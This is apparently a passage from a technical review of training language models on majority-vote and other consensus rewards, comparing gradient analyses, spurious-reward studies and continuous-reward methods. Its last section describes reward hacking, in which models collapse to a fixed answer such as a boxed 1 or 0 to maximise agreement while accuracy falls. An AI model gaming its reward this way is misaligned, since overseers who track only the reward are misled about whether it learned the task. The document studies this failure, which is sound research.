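Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the batch update under gold rewards and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update under majority-vote rewards on the same rollouts. Wilson and colleagues split the second into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - b)\, G_{\text{gold}} + M$$

The number $b$ is the shrinkage. It changes only the length of the step, much as a lower learning rate would. The vector $M$ is the misdirection, which turns the update away from the gold direction. If $R$ is the length of $M$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{gold}}$, the cosine between the two updates is

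$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1 - b}{\sqrt{(1-b)^2 + R^2}}$$

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts have wrong majorities, and their errors are typically as long as the gold gradients. If the errors have coherence $\rho_e$ and the gold gradients have coherence $\rho_g$, then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}$$

When the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e$ is zero and $R$ approaches zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. When they share a direction, $R$ never falls below $\varepsilon \sqrt{\rho_e / \rho_g}$ by much. The table works out $R$ with 30% wrong majorities and $\rho_g = 0.02$:

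| Prompts in the batch | $R$ with unrelated errors | $R$ with errors as coherent as the gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Random mistakes in the rewards are the simplest case of unrelated errors. If each gold reward $r$ of 0 or 1 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

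Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the gold update, ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With 20% of the rewards flipped, the average update is 60% as large as the gold update and points in the same direction.

### Measurements on five models

To test the theory, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every rollout. They could then compute the update that any reward would have produced on the same rollouts, without retraining.

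A cosine of 1 is too strict a standard for finite batches, since even two gold updates differ when they come from different prompts. The researchers therefore split the prompts into halves and compared updates across them. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average cosine was 0.842 between two gold updates, 0.831 between two majority-vote updates and 0.834 between one of each. To correct for the noise from sampling prompts, they divided the last figure by the geometric mean of the first two, which gives 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. The corrected cosine is an estimate, so it can slightly exceed 1.

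| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.01 (0.97 to 1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.07) |

In expectation, then, the majority-vote update points in nearly the same direction as the gold update on all five models, because the gold gradients align with one another more than the voting errors do. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients had an average cosine with one another of 0.022 on prompts with correct majorities and 0.0066 on prompts with wrong ones. The averages for the voting errors were 0.0004 and 0.0002, no higher than expected from a random reward.

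The most direct test compared two ways of corrupting the gold rewards used to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One flipped rewards at random. The other flipped about the same number by a shared rule, removing the reward from the longest correct rollouts and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
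| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The type of error mattered more than the number of errors here. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random did not measurably worsen the direction of the update, but flipping 20% by the shared rule turned it most of the way to a right angle with the gold update. At 30%, the shared rule turned it slightly past a right angle.

However, the corrected cosine is a lenient measure, since even a reward for matching the answer of one randomly chosen rollout scores 0.961. One reason may be that many rewards reinforce the same formatting habits. In the first batch of the gold-reward run on Qwen3-4B-Base, only 67% of the rollouts contained an answer that the program could read. Both gold and majority-vote rewards give 0 to the rest, so both push the model to finish and box an answer. Repeating the comparison with only the readable rollouts would show how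 much of the agreement concerns mathematics.

The main comparison also leaves out groups in which every rollout got the same gold reward, because the gold reward produces no gradient there. On Qwen3-4B-Base this excluded 92 of 256 prompts. The majority was correct on only about 34% of prompts in the first batch, so nearly all the excluded groups must have been entirely wrong. Majority voting still produces a gradient on these groups whenever the answers differ. Including them barely changed the corrected cosine (0.985), but it raised the misdirection $R$ in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75 and the angle between the two updates from about 22° to 28°.

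### From one update to a full training run

Similar updates can still produce different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice, once with gold rewards and once with majority votes. Both runs used the same prompts, in batches of 256 with 16 rollouts each. By step 20, maj@64 on MATH-500 had risen from 0.747 to 0.845 with gold rewards, but only to 0.772 with majority votes.

A larger batch should reduce misdirection, but doubling it to 512 prompts didn't clearly close the gap at step 10. A better explanation may be that small errors build up over time. The errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.400 for the gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have, at least over the nine steps Wilson and colleagues measured.

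Sampling the votes from the latest policy also matters. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current votes with votes from the original model. The two sets of labels were almost equally accurate (33% and 35% correct), but the old votes produced only 63% of the gold part of the update, compared with 98% for the current votes. This may also partly explain why the 1,024 updates on old votes did so much damage in He and colleagues' test.

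These training results come from one model and runs of only 26 steps. Each reward had only one run at step 20, although runs with different seeds differed by about 0.01 in maj@64 at step 10. The gradient measurements leave out the effect of the optimiser, which rescales gradients before applying them and can change their direction.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of missing labels varies widely. Wilson and colleagues collected six earlier comparisons in which models trained with fresh votes on questions that were not in the test. Voting achieved between 55% and 100% of the gain from gold rewards, averaging about 82%. The lowest figure was for Qwen3-14B-Base, the largest model.

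### Gains from random rewards

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, some of which improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with different rewards and measured the change in its MATH-500 score:

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | 27.1 |
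| Wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random, 1 or 0 with equal chance | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

(The gains for correct and majority answers differ by up to 0.6 points between published accounts of these runs.)

The third row is directly relevant to He and colleagues' experiment with 32 wrong majorities. Shao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a larger scale. They kept only problems on which the majority was wrong and rewarded that wrong answer, and their model gained 24.1 points. But Wu and colleagues found that the same kind of reward eventually made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse on MATH-500. Gains from wrong majorities may therefore depend on what a model learned before this training, and He and colleagues tested only a Qwen model.

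Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models.

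It is less clear how a random reward can strengthen a habit, since random rewards give every rollout an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%. With a 20% limit, a token at 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but the limit for a token at 0.85 would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restricts its rise. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to write. When they removed it, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, and the results varied greatly with the random seed.

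Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more concentrated, but concentration alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards on QwQ and Llama models, although Shao and colleagues saw little or no gain on Llama. Oertell and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, found no consistent gains from random rewards and attribute the reported ones partly to flaws in evaluation. Because these results conflict, a single run with a random reward is weak evidence about whether random rewards help.

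### The dispute over memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues attribute the Qwen results to memorised test questions. Given only the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct final answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. If they are right, a random reward only has to make the model state an answer it remembers.

To remove this possibility, Wu and colleagues generated 5- and 10-step arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved the model until its average score exceeded the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers produced little or no stable improvement, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly ruined the model.

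This is good evidence that spurious rewards don't teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about consensus, because Wu and colleagues didn't test an ordinary majority vote, which is right on some problems and wrong on others. A vote would also have worked poorly here because the answers to these problems had many decimal places, so two rollouts would rarely match exactly. The rewards in this experiment instead gave partial credit for close answers.

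*Spurious Rewards* contains evidence both for and against memorisation. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which came out after the model's training data was collected, rewards other than gold changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits with memorisation, since Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 problems word for word from their first 60%, but none of the AIME 2025 problems. However, the model stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it can't have been recalling those answers, although it may have remembered the method.

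The two explanations can both be true. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of Qwen models on questions they began answering correctly under spurious rewards, and attributes the change to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. The study assumed from the start that these questions had leaked, so it can show how recall might work but not how much of the total gain comes from it. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in ability.

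This uncertainty affects both accounts of consensus training. He and colleagues measured gains from wrong majorities on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and Wilson and colleagues evaluated on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found signs of memorisation in Qwen3 as well as Qwen2.5. Neither training experiment included a random reward for comparison. The uncertainty affects the gradient measurements less, because they don't rely on test scores and two of the five models were Llamas.

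### Which results each account explains

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different batch sizes. In a batch of one, the update comes entirely from one prompt's gradient, so a wrong label determines the whole update, whereas in a batch of 128 the same label contributes less than 1%. He and colleagues' single-problem runs are the batch-of-one case, and sharpening describes them well.

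| Result | Sharpening on each prompt | Errors cancelling across a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness changed in only 3 of 25 single-problem runs | Explains it | Doesn't apply to a batch of one |
| Majority-vote updates point in the gold direction | Doesn't explain it | Explains it |
| Random flips do little harm, but flips by a shared rule do a lot | Doesn't explain it | Explains it |
| Wrong majorities on unseen problems became correct | Doesn't explain it | Explains it |
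| Training on 32 wrong majorities raised other scores | Doesn't explain it | Explains it in part |
| Single answers improved much more than votes | Explains it | Doesn't explain it |
| Gold rewards led to better majorities | Explains it | Only if errors build up over many steps |

The result with 32 wrong majorities only partly fits the batch account. In Wilson and colleagues' data, majority-vote gradients still shared a direction on prompts where the majority was wrong, while the errors in those gradients did not. A model can therefore learn something useful from a batch of such prompts, but it might learn only the answer format or a habit such as code reasoning.

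Wilson and colleagues' own training run looks much like sharpening. On MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from training on gold rewards. But it raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples (maj@64) by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for gold rewards. Most of the benefit therefore came from the model giving its original majority answer more reliably. On the 134 hardest problems, single-answer accuracy rose from 18.5% to 37.4%, still well below the 50.3% maj@64 before training.

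Some of the improvement went beyond the original votes. The majority was initially wrong on 66 of those 134 problems, and by step 20 it was right on 13 of the 66. Only 3 of the 68 majorities that were initially correct became wrong. Sharpening each training prompt separately can't produce such changes on other problems.

The accounts differ most clearly in what they imply for longer training. Wilson et al. expect trouble when a model trains repeatedly on the same prompts and errors on those prompts accumulate, so they recommend fresh, varied prompts. He et al. found almost the opposite in runs of several hundred steps, where training on a few dozen problems stayed stable and training on thousands eventually collapsed. The runs in Wilson et al. ended after 26 steps, too early to show whether voting errors remain unrelated over several hundred steps.

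## Do continuous rewards beat majority votes?

No published comparison on mathematics shows that a reward beats a majority vote just because it can take more values. A plain frequency reward performs about as well as the vote. Some methods beat the vote, but they also use the model's confidence or change how the vote works. On open-ended text, a vote over exact answers is impossible, and the most typical output is only slightly better than a random one.

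### Five uses of agreement

In the table below, a near miss is an output close but not equal to the consensus, such as 41 when most rollouts end in 42. The rollouts in a unanimous group all give the same answer or, for longer texts, mean the same thing.

| Use of agreement | What it needs | Near misses | Unanimous group | Cost in training | Cost at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Extractable answers and a test for equality | Count as different answers | Returns the shared answer | None | Many outputs per question |
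| Majority-vote reward | The same | Get 0, like any other losing answer | No update | Many rollouts per prompt | One output |
| Frequency reward | The same, or a model that groups answers by meaning | Get credit only for their own votes | No update | The rollouts, plus any grouping model | One output |
| Average-similarity reward | A function that scores how alike two texts are | Get partial credit | Usually an update, based on small differences | The rollouts, plus a comparison for every pair | One output |
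| Centroid reward | A vector for each rollout | Get partial credit if the vectors are close | Usually an update, based on small differences | The rollouts, plus one distance per rollout in each round of estimation | One output |

Generating outputs usually takes far more compute than comparing them. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) say that embedding and clustering up to 64 outputs takes negligible compute compared with sampling them.

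The rewards lower in the table can take more values, but they also use a looser test for agreement. To isolate the effect of the extra values, an experiment has to use the same test for both rewards. It also needs groups with at least three different answers, because GRPO computes the same advantages from frequency and majority-vote rewards when a group has only two different answers, unless they tie.

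### EMPO

EMPO, short for Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization, applies a frequency reward to clusters of answers with the same meaning. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, handle each question as follows:

1. Sample several rollouts from the current policy (7 for mathematics, 12 for free-form questions).
2. Compare each final answer with one member of each existing cluster and add it to the first cluster that matches. If none matches, start a new cluster.
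3. Compute the semantic entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of rollouts in cluster $c$. Skip the question if $H$ is very high or very low.
4. Give each rollout a reward equal to its cluster's share.

This reward only approximately minimises the entropy. Differentiating $H$ gives an exact reward of $\log p_c$ instead of $p_c$. The difference is small in practice. For a group split 4, 2, 1 and 1, the logarithm gives advantages of +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, while EMPO gives +0.96, −0.58 and −1.35.

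Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 mathematics questions. Average accuracy over five tests rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for training with gold answers. The lead comes from three more correct problems on a 40-problem AMC test.

The EMPO paper doesn't include a model trained with TTRL, but Zhang, Yao and colleagues ran both methods in their experiments on CoVo. EMPO's average was equal to TTRL's on one model and 0.1 and 0.4 points lower on the other two. On mathematics, this is the closest thing to a clean test of a frequency reward against a majority vote, and it shows no benefit from the continuous reward.

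EMPO's clearer advantage is that it can train on free-form questions. For these, a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters decides whether two answers mean the same. It never sees the correct answer, although its own training did use labelled examples. Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained on 18,000 questions from many subjects and tested on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Before training | Five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | Gold answers |
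|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

Much of the gain probably comes from answering in the right format. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so the smallest model's 6.8% is below what guessing would score, and five worked examples helped it slightly more than EMPO did. On the two larger models, EMPO raised scores by 3 to 7 points more than the worked examples did.

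Looser matching made this training possible, but a majority vote could use the same clusters by giving the largest a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Zhang, Wu and colleagues didn't try this, so we can't tell from their results whether rewarding clusters in proportion to their size helps.

The quality of the matching clearly matters. Training with an earlier, weaker clustering model led to frequent reward hacking. The better model avoided this and added only 5% to 18% to the training time on free-form questions.

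### Votes with confidence weights and subgroups

*Beyond Majority Voting* reports larger gains over TTRL, but its rewards are still 0 or 1. Wang, Wang and colleagues divide the rollouts into subgroups and hold a separate vote for each. Each vote uses a random resample of the whole group, with answers weighted in proportion to the model's confidence. A rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the winner of its subgroup's vote.

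An answer in second place can therefore win in some subgroups. Ignoring confidence weights, its expected reward is the chance that it wins the vote in a resampled subgroup. This would equal the frequency reward if each subgroup contained only one rollout, and would approach the ordinary majority-vote reward if the subgroups were very large.

On four models, the method's average over four mathematics tests was 1.8 to 4.4 points higher than TTRL's, for about 10% more computation. The ablation separates the two changes:

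| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain vote (TTRL) | 16.5 | 9.9 | 47.1 | 27.4 |
| One vote with confidence weights | 16.7 | 11.1 | 47.9 | 26.9 |
| Subgroup votes without weights | 20.4 | 11.8 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
| Subgroup votes with weights | 22.5 | 14.9 | 52.7 | 31.0 |

Each AIME test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. By that measure, either change alone made little difference in seven of the eight cases. The two changes together added 3.6 to 6.0 points, or one to two problems.

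More accurate labels alone also did little to improve performance. On the 1.5B model, using confidence weights in a single vote raised pseudo-label accuracy from 25.4% to 29.6%, but the trained model scored about the same as with TTRL. This fits the batch-level account, in which the pattern of errors matters more than their number.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) uses a continuous reward. Its method, DARE, starts with the frequency reward but gives more weight to answers the model reached with low entropy. It then removes very rare answers and adds a bonus for uncommon but confident ones. DARE beat TTRL by an average of 2.6 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 2.0 points on Qwen3-1.7B across five tests.

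The bonus does less than it seems to. If $n$ of $M$ rollouts give an answer and its average token entropy is $u$, the bonus is $\alpha(1 - n/M)(1 - u)$, where $\alpha$ sets its strength. When all the answers have the same entropy and none is removed, the total reward is

$$\frac{n}{M} + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)(1-u) = \alpha(1-u) + \left[1 - \alpha(1-u)\right]\frac{n}{M}$$

This is the frequency reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so GRPO produces the same advantages as it would without the bonus. Any difference between DARE and a plain frequency reward must therefore come from confidence or from removing rare answers.

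Du, Huang and Li also argue that a vote discards information. They prove that a majority-vote reward contains no more information about correctness than the answer itself. But the same is true of any reward computed from the answer and the vote counts, including a frequency reward, so the theorem is no reason to prefer either one.

### A direct comparison on video questions

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding*, compared two rewards and kept everything else the same. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts video, on multiple-choice questions about unusual events. One reward was an ordinary majority vote. The other weighted each rollout by $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is now the rollout's average token entropy, and rewarded it with its answer's share of the total weight. They also reduced the reward for answers with a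 share below 20%.

| Test | Prompt | Before training | Majority vote | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSAD | Answer only | 85.8% | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| MSAD | With reasoning | 82.5% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| UCF-Crime | Answer only | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| UCF-Crime | With reasoning | 83.3% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| ECVA | Answer only | 85.6% | 90.5% | 91.5% |
| ECVA | With reasoning | 75.8% | 87.8% | 90.0% |

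The weighted share won all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.9 points. The tests have 240 to 410 videos each, so these leads amount to two to nine videos. The paper reports no repeated runs.

The extra reward values seem unlikely to have produced these gains. Each group had three rollouts, and a filter discarded groups without a majority, so every remaining group was either unanimous or split two to one. In one of the paper's examples, two rollouts chose A and one chose D, with weighted shares of 0.675 and 0.325. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.71 and −1.41, the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. Continuous and majority-vote rewards affect a split group differently only if the lone rollout is confident enough to outweigh the other two combined.

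The two rewards also give the same advantages in unanimous groups. Li, Duan and colleagues add an imaginary fourth rollout with reward 0 when they compute the mean and standard deviation for these groups. Each real rollout then gets an advantage of +0.58 under both rewards, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

The paper describes adding the imaginary rollout only to unanimous groups, so we can only guess whether the program also adds it to split groups. If it does, the two methods give different rewards. In the example, the lone rollout would get −0.33 under the weighted share and −1.00 under the vote.

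A test of group size also suggests that the reward values matter little. On MSAD with answers only, accuracy was 93.75% with two rollouts per question and 92.5% with three. With two rollouts, only unanimous groups pass the filter, so the two rewards are identical.

### Why a denser reward can be worse

A reward is denser if it distinguishes more of the rollouts in a group. This helps only if the distinctions reflect correctness.

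In the earlier group, four rollouts end in 42, two in 41, one in 40 and one in 7. If 42 is correct, the majority-vote reward equals the gold reward. The denser frequency reward introduces an error by penalising 40 and 7 more than 41, although all three are equally wrong.

Wilson and colleagues measured the effect of this on the update. They tested a "random vote", which picks one rollout at random and rewards every rollout with the same answer. The chance that a rollout earns this reward is the share of the group that gave its answer, so on average the random vote is a frequency reward. (This match is exact only without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the measurement left out.) The table compares it with other rewards on the same rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

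| Reward | Rollouts scored differently from gold | Average alignment of errors across prompts | Corrected cosine with the gold update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
| Gold with random flips | 20.4% | 0.0012 | 1.011 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 23.3% | 0.0016 | 0.975 |
| Random vote | 18.9% | 0.0063 | 0.961 |

Random flips and the random vote mislabelled similar numbers of rollouts, but only the random vote measurably turned the update away from the gold direction. Its errors are more aligned because it favours common answers on every prompt, including those where the majority is right and the majority vote therefore makes no errors.

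A corrected cosine of 0.961 (95% interval 0.942 to 0.989) corresponds to an angle of about 16°. This is a small deviation, measured on one model before training, and it is consistent with EMPO scoring the same as TTRL or slightly lower. However, a frequency reward does less harm than a majority vote when the second most common answer is correct.

Wilson and colleagues didn't measure average-similarity or centroid rewards. These could have a similar bias because they favour typical outputs on every prompt, and they may reward typical wording as well as typical answers. But the bias need not be severe. A learned reward model, which also gives continuous scores, reached a corrected cosine of 0.982 even though its errors were far more aligned than the random vote's.

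### Choosing among open-ended outputs

An average-similarity or centroid reward assumes that the most typical output is better than the others. One can test this without training by sampling many outputs, choosing the most central one and checking whether it is better than a random one.

In experiments from June 2026, Ontalvilla and colleagues found that central news summaries were only slightly better than randomly chosen ones. One reason they suggest is that summaries of the same article are too alike for selection to help much.

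In November 2026, Ahmed and Elafifi examined more open-ended writing, using 120 prompts that asked for ideas, creative writing or general answers. They sampled up to 64 outputs for each prompt, clustered them by embedding and returned the most central member of the largest cluster. GPT-4o-mini then scored that output from 1 to 10. For comparison, they used 50 mathematics problems and clustered only the final answers.

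| Model | Open-ended, single output | Open-ended, largest cluster | Mathematics, single output | Mathematics, largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.62 | 7.91 | 59% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.83 | 8.12 | 23% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.92 | 8.10 | 19% | 29% |

The gain on open-ended prompts was at most 0.3 points, and this overstates the typical gain because the table shows the best of six sample sizes. In the detailed analysis of Qwen, only a sample size of 64 gave a gain clearly above zero (0.24 points, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.44). On 80 questions with longer factual answers, selection made no measurable difference.

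GPT-4o-mini's scores are an imperfect measure, but they don't seem to be the cause of the small gains. Two people who scored 100 of the answers without seeing its scores ranked them much as it did, with a correlation of 0.79.

The outputs varied too little. For half of the open-ended prompts, at least 97% of Qwen's outputs fell into a single cluster. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in the factors they listed. The embeddings cover whole responses, so answers with the same layout but different content can look more alike than they are. Before instruction tuning, the same model's outputs were much more varied, with a median of 38% in the largest cluster.

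Making the sampling more random didn't help. At a temperature of 1.5, choosing an output from the largest cluster scored 0.64 points below a single output at the normal temperature.

Clustering made almost no difference either. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the most central of all 64 outputs, scored within 0.03 points of choosing from the largest cluster.

When nearly all the rollouts in a group fall into one cluster, a frequency reward based on cluster size often gives no training signal. An average-similarity reward still ranks them, and GRPO scales up the small differences. Ahmed and Elafifi's results suggest that the top-ranked output is only slightly better than the rest.

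A small advantage could still add up over many updates, so training can achieve more than selection does. Consensus GRPO, for example, improved Llama's news summaries far more than decoding did.

There is little evidence on which reward is best for open-ended text. Average similarity gave less stable results than EMPO in Jiang and colleagues' runs, and Latent-GRPO has not yet been compared with a vote. None of these studies ran all three rewards that a fair test would need: 1 for belonging to the largest cluster, the share of the group in the output's own cluster, and average similarity. The test would train the same model separately with each reward, using the same prompts and embeddings. Comparing the first two rewards would show the effect of proportional rewards, and comparing the last two would show the effect of partial credit.

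## How do models exploit a consensus reward?

A model can earn the highest possible consensus reward by giving the same output every time, and some models have come close to doing this in long training runs with majority votes. Others stop answering some questions correctly, one question at a time, while their average score still rises. In theory, similarity and centroid rewards have the same weakness, but the published runs are too short to show whether models learn to exploit it.

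### Why one fixed output earns the maximum reward

Suppose that for one prompt the policy gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, and that the group is large enough for vote shares to match these probabilities. A majority-vote reward pays 1 for the most probable answer, so the average reward is that answer's probability. A frequency reward pays $p_a$ to every rollout that gives $a$. An average-similarity reward pays a rollout its expected similarity to another random output. The expected rewards are therefore

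$$\text{vote: } \max_a p_a \qquad \text{frequency: } \sum_a p_a^2 \qquad \text{similarity: } \mathbb{E}_{y, y'}\left[u(y, y')\right]$$

The correct answer appears in none of these expressions. All three reach their maximum when a single output has probability 1, whatever that output is. (For similarity, this requires a function $u$ that scores identical texts at least as high as any other pair. A reward equal to negative distance from a centroid also reaches its maximum, zero, when all the vectors coincide.)

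The table compares four policies on a set of mathematics problems. The first gives the correct answer 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time.

| Policy | Vote reward | Frequency reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually correct, with scattered errors | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Always correct | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| A different fixed wrong answer to each problem | 1 | 1 | 0% |
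| The answer 1 to every problem | 1 | 1 | The share of problems whose answer is 1 |

Sharpening leads towards one fixed answer per problem, right or wrong, whereas the last policy ignores the problem. The last three policies receive the same reward, so which one training reaches depends on which is easiest to learn from the current weights. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) make this argument for majority votes in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, and expect the degenerate solution whenever it is easier to learn than the task.

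Exploitation could plausibly start on hard problems. Suppose 3 of 32 rollouts end in 1, perhaps because the model defaults to small numbers when it can't solve a problem, and no other answer appears more than twice. The vote makes 1 the pseudo-label, and GRPO gives those three rollouts an advantage of +3.11. If this happens on many hard problems, the updates share a direction and add up. Wilson and colleagues found that errors with a shared direction do the most damage. Nobody has traced a collapse back to this process step by step, but it would explain why models collapse sooner on harder training sets.

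### One answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards, using 16 prompts per step and 32 rollouts per prompt. They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems. When the model trained on either 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, its accuracy matched that of training with gold rewards. When it trained on the harder DAPO collection of about 17,400 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold rewards, then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and fell steeply. The peak was about 75% of the gold-reward run's final performance.

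As accuracy fell, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200 the model was answering every prompt with a boxed 1, surrounded by a few unrelated words. When asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then the boxed 1.

This collapse began before the model had seen any problem twice, since the first 600 steps, at 16 prompts per step, covered 9,600 different problems. The fresh prompts that Wilson and colleagues recommend evidently don't prevent this failure. They may even contribute to it, because only a rule that ignores the prompt produces agreement on every new problem.

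The training included a weak KL penalty. If a policy puts all its probability on one output that the original model would produce once in a billion samples, the KL divergence is $\ln(10^9)$, or 20.7. With the coefficient of 0.001 used here, the penalty is only 0.02, far less than the reward the model gains by raising its agreement from 0.6 to 1.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test, so a small validation set showed when to stop. They held out 1% of DAPO for this, about 174 problems, but those problems need correct answers.
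- **Fixed labels.** They took all the votes from the original model before training and never updated them. Training became stable and reached accuracy similar to the peak with fresh votes.
- **Easier problems.** They kept only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the original model's accuracy or, without labels, by the size of its majorities. The model did not collapse in three passes, which take about as many steps as one pass through the full set.

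Fixed labels remove the incentive. If 3% of the stored labels are 1, a model that always answers 1 earns an average reward of 0.03 instead of 1. But fixed labels don't prevent every failure. In He and colleagues' test, a thousand updates on a single round of votes reduced accuracy on three competitions to zero. The easy subset seems to work for a different reason. Agreement on it quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there, so most groups were nearly unanimous and gave little signal. Shafayat and colleagues note that the model could still collapse with more training.

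A second, larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, behaved similarly. It was stable on MATH, collapsed on DAPO and did not collapse on the easy third.

#### Correct reasoning with the answer 0

In another collapse, the model still reasoned correctly but gave wrong final answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Scores improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Every rollout for both questions answered 0, so each earned the full reward.

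The vote depends only on the final answer, which is the only part of the output that went wrong here. Once all the rollouts agree, their advantages are zero, so the reward doesn't push the model to change its reasoning either. It is unclear why one model kept its reasoning and the other replaced it with unrelated words. When the model kept its reasoning, a person could spot the problem by reading a single output, but a program that tracks only the reward would report perfect training.

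Rahman and colleagues also tested which models can learn from votes. They trained on 1,024 problems, taking a vote among 16 rollouts per problem and updating on 8 of them. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, improved and stayed stable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its vote reward rose.

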